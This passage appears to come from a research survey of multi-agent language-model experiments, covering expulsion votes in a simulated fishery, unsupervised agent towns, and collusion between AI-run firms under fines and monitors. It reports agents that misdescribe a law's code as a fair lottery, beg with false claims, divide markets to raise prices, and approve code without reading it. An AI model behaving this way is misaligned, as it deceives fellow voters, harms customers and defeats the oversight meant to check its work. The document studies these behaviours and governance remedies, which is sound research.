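Rehm traces much of the failure under scarcity to the ballot. Across all three levels, the agents put 2,171 valid proposals to a vote.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion that would take effect later, if at all | 4.5% | 7.1% |

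Proposals to expel a named member were the third most common type, after catch limits and welfare, and by far the least successful. The agents proposing them rarely wrote a name into the program itself. They wrote impersonal rules, and the checker then showed whom each rule would expel. Under fatal scarcity, agents voted for their own proposal about two thirds of the time when it would expel someone else, but 19 per cent of the time when it would expel them.

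Self-interest does not fully explain these votes. A law that expels one of five members benefits the other four, and three votes are enough to pass it. Yet under fatal scarcity, members whom a law would have spared voted for it only 18 per cent of the time.

One reason may be that most of these laws went far beyond a single expulsion. Of the 118 laws under fatal scarcity that named victims, 91 would have removed two or more. This sounds excessive in a lake that can feed four, but it can be what the arithmetic requires once the group has waited too long. A stock of S fish can support k members, at seven fish each, only if the fish left over grow back to at least S:

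2 × (S − 7k) ≥ S, which means S ≥ 14k

A full lake of 56 fish supports four members. If all five keep fishing, they take 35, and the remaining 21 grow back to 42, enough to support three. After another such round, the stock is 14, which supports one. To survive, the group must lose one member if it acts at the start, or four if it waits two rounds.

The timing of actual expulsions fits this. In seven runs, the agents first expelled a member in the opening rounds, and all seven runs succeeded. In six others, they waited until the second half of the game, and only one of those runs succeeded. Rehm warns that groups healthy enough to act early might have survived anyway.

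Only one of the 91 larger expulsions passed. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed it in round 5, after the stock had fallen critically low. It removed four of the five members, including the proposer, and three of those four voted for it. Among runs with ordinary majority voting and no treasury or extended reasoning, this was the only one that got through fatal scarcity without starvation. It counts as a success even though only one member remained in the fishery. The program was described as using a fair lottery, but its code ranked members by how long they had been in the game. The voters could not have noticed, because their ballots showed a summary and a list of names instead of the code.

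### The same law, now or later

Some expulsion laws apply only under a condition, such as the fish stock being below a certain level, that is not yet met when the members vote. The checker then finds nobody to remove, and no victim appears on the ballot. These laws passed more often than other expulsion laws, but they may also have differed from them in many other ways.

To isolate the effect, Rehm took one such law from a game and asked the eight models to vote on slightly altered copies. The copies varied in whether the law took effect at once or in a later round, and in whether it removed a member or only raised that member's catch limit. The second column below is calculated from the differences Rehm reports.

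| When the law takes effect | Approval if it raises a member's limit | Approval if it removes the member |
|---|---|---|
| At once, with the member named | 60% | 8% |
| Later, with nobody named | 63% | 55% |

Voters hardly cared about timing when the law was harmless. When it removed somebody, delay raised approval almost sevenfold.

They had noticed the removal. Two thirds of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned it in their own words when explaining their vote. Showing them the full code instead of the summary lowered approval of both versions, to 4 and 35 per cent, but left the relative gap as wide as before.

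The missing name was not the main reason either. In a follow-up, a ballot that announced the immediate removal of one agent won 15 per cent approval when the agent was unnamed and 9 per cent when it was named. For delayed laws, naming the future victim cut approval by 39 percentage points if the victim was the voter and by 5.5 points if it was another agent.

Rehm reads this as evidence that the form of a decision matters more than the agents' ethical beliefs. A less damning explanation is that voting for a conditional law is less drastic than voting for a certain removal, because the law may never take effect and voters may hope that its existence alone will prevent the crisis. Of the 66 delayed expulsion laws that groups adopted, only 24 belonged to runs that later removed anyone.

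The result still points to a risk in letting agents write their own rules. A majority can pass a law in good times that expels a blameless member when conditions worsen, and the preview meant to inform voters will not show this. The resource pool in an earlier section could protect its members by making expulsion depend on their record of offences.

### How a sentence changes the vote

In a separate test, Rehm collected 5,760 votes on a law that expelled one named member, either the voter or a peer. The law stayed the same, but some ballots included a note.

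Without a note, voters accepted their own removal 4 per cent of the time under abundance, 8 per cent under duress and 34 per cent under fatal scarcity. Under fatal scarcity, a note praising such sacrifices as a virtue raised the rate to 91 per cent, and a note telling agents to pursue their own interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. These effects are large, but both notes come close to telling the agent how to vote. An owner could apparently make an agent that almost never volunteers to leave by adding a sentence to its instructions.

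Another note allowed expulsion only after a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. This lowered approval of removing a peer by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 for a note that the expelled agent would not survive. Rehm finds it striking that the procedural note had the larger effect, but the voters may simply have been following the rules, since the proposed law met none of the stated conditions.

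That note describes expulsion as a sanction, but the law put to the vote called for expelling a member who had done nothing wrong, for the benefit of the rest. Such an expulsion helps only by leaving fewer members to feed, because it gives the others no reason to behave differently.

### What else could save the group?

Rehm tried three changes under fatal scarcity. In one, a single agent could enact laws without a vote. In another, the agents reasoned at length before proposing and voting. In the third, the treasury started with 100 units, which the agents could distribute by passing a law. The last column is the sum of Rehm's averages, with runs that ended early counted as having no survivors.

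| Arrangement | Successful runs, of 40 | Members still in the game at the end, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No laws | 0 | 18 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 18 |
| One agent decides | 6 | 19 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 11 | 33 |
| Majority vote with a stocked treasury | 11 | 56 |

The vote was not the only obstacle, since giving power to a single ruler did not solve the problem. The ruler enacted every expulsion it proposed, but success rose only to 15 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. Rulers also passed few laws of any kind, about three per run, compared with almost eleven in the groups that reasoned at length.

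Extended reasoning and the treasury each raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. All eleven successful groups with extended reasoning expelled at least one member, whereas ten of the eleven successful groups with the treasury kept all five. Agents with the treasury also proposed far fewer expulsions.

The treasury held enough food that no group needed to expel anyone. Five members together need seven more fish per round than the shrunken lake can provide, so the treasury's 100 units would cover the gap for 14 rounds, and the game lasts only 12. Even so, 29 of the 40 groups failed, and five of the eight models never succeeded, although they only had to agree on how to share the food.

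The results under duress also suggest that reluctance to expel only partly explains the failures. No one had to leave at that level, but the group needed to save some of its early surplus. With laws available, it succeeded in only two of 40 runs. On average, these groups took more than the sustainable catch in about half of the rounds they completed.

### Is it better for the group?

Unlike cooperation in the earlier dilemmas, expulsion under fatal scarcity helps four members but harms the fifth. Whether collective welfare rises depends on how we measure it. It rises if we count survivors, since four members survive instead of none, or if we add up what the members eat over the whole game. Rehm's measure of success leaves out expelled members, so a group that keeps one member and expels four scores as well as a group that keeps all five.

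The case for a lottery agreed in advance is stronger. If the group is otherwise sure to collapse, a fair draw to expel one member gives each of the five an 80 per cent chance of staying, so even a purely selfish agent should accept the lottery beforehand. After the draw, the loser has every reason to vote against it. A group that wants such a rule therefore has to adopt it before anyone knows who will lose and make it hard to repeal. The delayed laws were adopted before anyone knew who would lose, which may be part of their appeal.

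But the argument requires a fair draw, and the only law that promised a lottery didn't include one. It also requires certainty that the group will otherwise collapse. Agents that badly misjudge how many fish they can take may also misjudge the risk of collapse, and expel a member when catching less would have been enough. These models managed the lake poorly even when everyone could survive, so their refusal to expel one another may not be the first thing a designer should change. A reserve built up in good times would spare them the choice, but in Rehm's successful runs the experimenter had provided the reserve.

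### Unsupervised towns

Agents could also expel one another in five simulated towns run by the company Emergence AI. Yetman (2026) described the towns in a November news story, *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, and the company's own account is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). Each town had ten agents, which needed energy to stay alive and were told not to steal, attack others or set fires. They could make laws or remove a member with 70 per cent of the vote. After 15 days, all ten agents were alive in the towns run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, although Yetman reports 683 crimes in Gemini's town and no violence in Claude's. All the agents died in the Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini towns, and three survived in a town that mixed all four models. Claude's agents were sometimes dishonest, with 18 confirmed cases of an agent begging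 for credits by falsely claiming to have none. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town and say that repeated runs had similar outcomes but different numbers.

Nothing in these towns enforced the rules. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town with Grok agents and added sanctions, but the worst offender, whose role was to provoke conflict, carried on as before. They also designed a system that refused to carry out criminal actions, which stopped the crimes completely.

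## Sanctions against collusion between language model firms

Collusion between firms is cooperation that harms outsiders. When two firms agree to produce less, they overcome their own social dilemma, but their customers pay higher prices. A fishing group that agrees to catch less, by contrast, preserves the lake and need not harm anyone outside the group. A designer who cares about the firms' customers has to get the firms to compete again.

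### Output, price and profit

Suppose two firms sell the same good and decide in each round how much to make. The price depends on how much they bring to market together:

price = 100 − total output / 2

Economists call this Cournot competition. The table shows three possible outcomes if each unit costs 40 to make. The customers' benefit is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they pay.

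| Outcome | Total output | Price | Profit of both firms | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive: the price falls to cost | 120 | 40 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Duopoly: each firm maximizes its own profit | 80 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Monopoly: the firms maximize their joint profit | 60 | 70 | 1,800 | 900 |

The duopoly outcome is a Nash equilibrium in which each firm makes 40 units and earns 800. If both cut back to 30 units, each earns 900. But a firm that expects its rival to make 30 does best by making 45, which earns it about 1,013 and leaves the rival with 675, so the cartel breaks up if they play only one round. Over many rounds, each firm may keep to 30 units because it expects the other to retaliate, even if they never communicate.

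Moving from duopoly to monopoly output adds 200 to the firms' combined profits and costs the customers 700. Collective welfare therefore falls by 500, unless we count only the two firms, in which case it rises.

### Dividing the market

Firms that sell several goods can also collude by leaving some of them to each other. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied this in a market with two goods, A and B, whose prices both follow the formula above. In their main setup, one firm makes A for 40 and B for 50, and the other makes A for 50 and B for 40.

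In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the good it can produce more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. A firm can easily notice a breach of this arrangement by checking whether its rival has entered its market.

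Two copies of the same language model ran the firms for 50 rounds. They could not send each other messages and were told to maximize long-run profit. In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely and never re-entered a market they had left. Customers' benefit fell to 73 per cent of its level in the Nash equilibrium. Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested divided the market, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt customers.

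### A public institution with fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used this market to compare three regimes. In one, nobody governed the firms. In another, each firm's prompt contained a written prohibition on coordinating output, dividing markets and restricting production. It warned that decisions might be monitored, but no penalty ever followed. In the third regime, an institution with four parts could impose sanctions:

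- The manifest is a public file, fixed before the run, that lists the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them and the penalties. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this map of states and moves a governance graph.
- The Oracle is an ordinary program that turns market data into cases. It looks for synchronized changes in output, output that stays unusually similar across firms, concentrated markets and specialized firms.
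- The Controller applies penalties, but only those the manifest permits for a firm in its current state.
- The log permanently records every case, penalty and change of state. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can check which rules were in force.

A firm starts in good standing and first receives a warning. If the problem persists, the Controller fines it 35 per cent of its profit for the round, then 75 per cent and finally 100 per cent, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it suspends the firm for several rounds, during which the firm can't produce anything.

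Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined firm that has two clean rounds in a row can earn a credit to lower its fine by one level. But it gets no relief while the market remains too concentrated.

The system deducts the fine from the firm's profit and adds a notice to each firm's prompt every round. In round 25 of one run, the notice to a firm run by GPT-5 Mini listed its penalty rate of 100 per cent, the $3,028.20 it had paid so far and the two clean rounds it needed for relief. It also included advice to diversify and the other firm's status. Nobody retrains the models during a run, so a fine can change a firm's behaviour only through the text in its prompt.

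The fines are large compared with the gain from collusion. Perfect division earns each firm an extra 356 per round, while a 35 per cent fine on its profit of 1,800 costs it 630. According to the compliance calculation in the section on obligations, this fine deters a selfish firm if the chance that a round of collusion leads to a fine is at least 57 per cent. At the highest fine rate, a 20 per cent chance is enough.

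### How the tiers work

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues assigned each run a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on two measures, concentration and specialization. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a good. It is 0.5 if two firms split the market evenly and 1 if one firm has all of it. Specialization is the standard deviation of the amounts a firm makes of the two goods, divided by their average. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both goods and 1 if it makes only one.

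The tier depends on how far these measures exceed their values in the Nash equilibrium:

| Tier | Specialization above Nash | | Concentration above Nash | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Not above | and | Not above | – |
| 1, mild | Up to 25% | and | Up to 15% | – |
| 2, moderate | More than 25% | or | More than 15% | – |
| 3, strong | More than 75% | or | More than 50% | More than 50% and 30% |
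| 4, severe | More than 150% | or | More than 80% | More than 100% and 50% |

With the costs above, perfect division puts specialization 267 per cent and concentration 86 per cent above their Nash levels, well into tier 4.

### Results

The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with a copy of itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs per regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

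| | No governance | Written prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Total profit per run, both firms | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution lowered the average tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, lowering the average tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok but raising it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

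The threat of penalties alone was not enough to prevent collusion. The Controller penalized at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for enough rounds in a row.

The comparison slightly favours the institution, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues piloted several versions of it and kept one that worked well, whereas the prohibition was a single fixed text. However, they collected new runs for the final comparison, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

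### Severe collusion that helps customers

The tiers measure how the firms divide production, not what customers pay. The table below, calculated from the price formula and the tier rules, shows how far tiers and prices can diverge. Both firms follow the same pattern, each with its own cheaper good.

| Units of cheaper and dearer good per firm | Price of each good | Profit per firm | Customers' benefit | Tier |
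|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (Nash equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (perfect division) | 70.0 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 3,613 | 4 |
| 38.2 and 21.8 | 70.0 | 1,582 | 1,800 | 0 |

The third pattern is plausible. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in Lin's market often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. This counts as severe collusion, yet customers pay less than in the Nash equilibrium. The firms earn about the same as in that equilibrium because each mostly makes the good it can produce cheaply. Forcing them to diversify could leave everyone worse off.

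In the last row, both firms restrict output but keep selling both goods. Customers pay the full monopoly price, and the tier is zero. The Oracle might notice if both firms cut production in the same round, but they could cut it gradually.

The Oracle also uses concentration and specialization to open cases, so the tiers largely measure whether firms stopped doing what the institution fined them for. The profits don't show whether customers gained. Two firms in the Nash equilibrium would have earned about 72,000 between them over 25 rounds, the minimum length of a run. The ungoverned firms therefore earned at most 11 per cent more than the equilibrium profit on average, compared with 25 per cent more under perfect division. Profits were lower under the institution, but fines reduce profits even if prices stay the same.

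The experiment shows convincingly that the institution changed the firms' behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that it protected customers.

### Was it the fine or the notice?

Firms under the institution received fines, but also a report on their own conduct every round and advice on how to improve. Firms under the written prohibition received neither the reports nor the advice. To separate the effect of the fines from that of the reports and advice, the researchers would need a regime with the same reports and advice but no fines.

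Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, came closer to separating them, though in a task without a market. Two agents check each other's code and are allowed to approve it only after reading a complete record of the work, which is too long to send. They earn more by approving without reading it, and most pairs eventually do. Cahyono waited until this had happened twice and then penalized further approvals. The table shows how often both agents still approved.

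| Model | No penalty | Unexplained penalty | Penalty with an audit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The penalty alone had no significant effect. An explanation made a large difference for one model and a small one, if any, for the other two. Removing the cause worked for all three. Once the agents could send complete records, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work. Cahyono's agents had also already formed a habit, whereas the first sanction in Bracale Syrnikov's market took effect around round 5 on average. Collusion may be harder to break if an institution starts later.

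But unexplained penalties can work. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies on two DeepSeek-V3.1 firms that set prices instead of quantities. On Garra's scale, 0 is the Nash equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price on this scale |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 0.24 |
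| Damages that grow with past overcharging, deducted without explanation | 0.08 |
| A third seller that sets random prices near the old Nash price | −0.37 |

The firms under the damages rule saw only that their profits were lower, and their notes showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Adding a competitor worked best and did not require accusing anyone of collusion, although it pushed prices below the new Nash level. These results come from seven runs per remedy, using the prompt that had produced the highest prices.

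*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a pricing game in which a language model acted as a warden and set the fines. These amounted to a few per cent of profits and barely reduced collusion. The governance graph had fixed rules and could take a firm's whole profit, so the size and predictability of its fines may explain why it reduced collusion more.

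### Can a written prohibition work?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably bind agents that are trying to maximize profit. That is true of their own prohibition, but a simple instruction to avoid collusion worked in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026). Two GPT-5-mini firms had been charging 57 per cent more than the competitive price. With the instruction, they charged 29 per cent less. The same model divided the market more under Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' prohibition.

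The task may explain the difference. A firm can easily obey an instruction not to collude on prices by charging less. In the market with two goods, it has to make more of a good that costs it more to produce to obey the prohibition, while the same text includes an instruction to maximize its profit.

A weaker model may also misinterpret the instruction. In *Collusion Risks*, a small DeepSeek model told to avoid collusion raised its average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and earned less. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. Even if a prohibition works in a test, a firm that profits from collusion has no reason to include it in its agent's prompt.

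### False accusations

A firm can specialize without colluding. If its rival makes 80 units of a good that costs the firm 50 per unit to make, the firm does best by making only 10, whatever it expects in later rounds.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that outcomes alone can't reveal collusion, because a cartel depends on how its members would respond to cheating. They test this by copying a running market, forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price and watching what its rival does. Two pairs of small trained models charged the same high prices and earned the same profits, but in one pair the rival matched a 10 per cent cut in full, which made cheating unprofitable, while in the other the rival ignored the cut and cheating was profitable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran no such test, so we don't know how many of their ungoverned firms were colluding in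 this sense and how many had settled on the cheaper good without colluding.

Customers pay the same high price whatever its cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. A firm that charges too much because it misreads the market needs better information, and fining it for conspiracy would falsely accuse it of colluding.

Fixed thresholds can cause false accusations too. Under the governance graph, a fined firm gets relief only if concentration is at most 0.65. In this market's Nash equilibrium, concentration is 0.54, so firms that compete can meet the standard. If their costs were 30 and 60 instead of 40 and 50, equilibrium concentration would be 0.83, and firms that competed perfectly could never meet the standard. The designer therefore has to know the firms' costs, which real firms usually keep secret.

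Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say they set the thresholds to keep false accusations rare. A direct test would be to place firms programmed to compete under the same institution and count the fines they receive.

### Beyond two firms

Collusion is usually easier with few firms. In Keppo's experiments with a DeepSeek model, prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level with two firms, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. An institution tested on two firms may have less collusion to correct in a larger market, but identifying which firms are coordinating with each other will also be harder.

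Public data help the colluders as well as the Oracle. When one of Keppo's two firms could not see its rival's past prices, the markup fell from 22 to 7 per cent. A regulator could collect the data without showing them to the firms, but its decisions would then be harder for outsiders to check.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect the governance graph to work in other settings if designers replace the signals that the Oracle detects. Ng and Shen tried this in their barter market. The regulator in the earlier comparison was an adapted governance graph that checked for traders that often cheated, produced little or repeatedly cheated the same partner. Honest traders earned slightly more than with messages alone, and their earnings were more equal than under any other arrangement. The result comes from a single run, so it only hints that the design transfers.

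A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), proposes building the institution into the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. This requires every owner to install that software. In an open market, a firm could run its agent on other software, and the institution could then only observe the agent's sales and try to collect fines from the firm.

In Ng and Shen's market, an offence was easy to define because a cheater took goods and delivered nothing. Collusion is harder to define because it looks much like the cooperation that other designers want. If five agents each take exactly 10 tons of fish from a lake every month, their catches are unusually similar, which the Oracle treats as one sign of collusion. The catches alone don't show whether the agents are saving the fish or driving up their price. To tell the difference, the designer has to know whom the agreement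 harms, including people outside the system.
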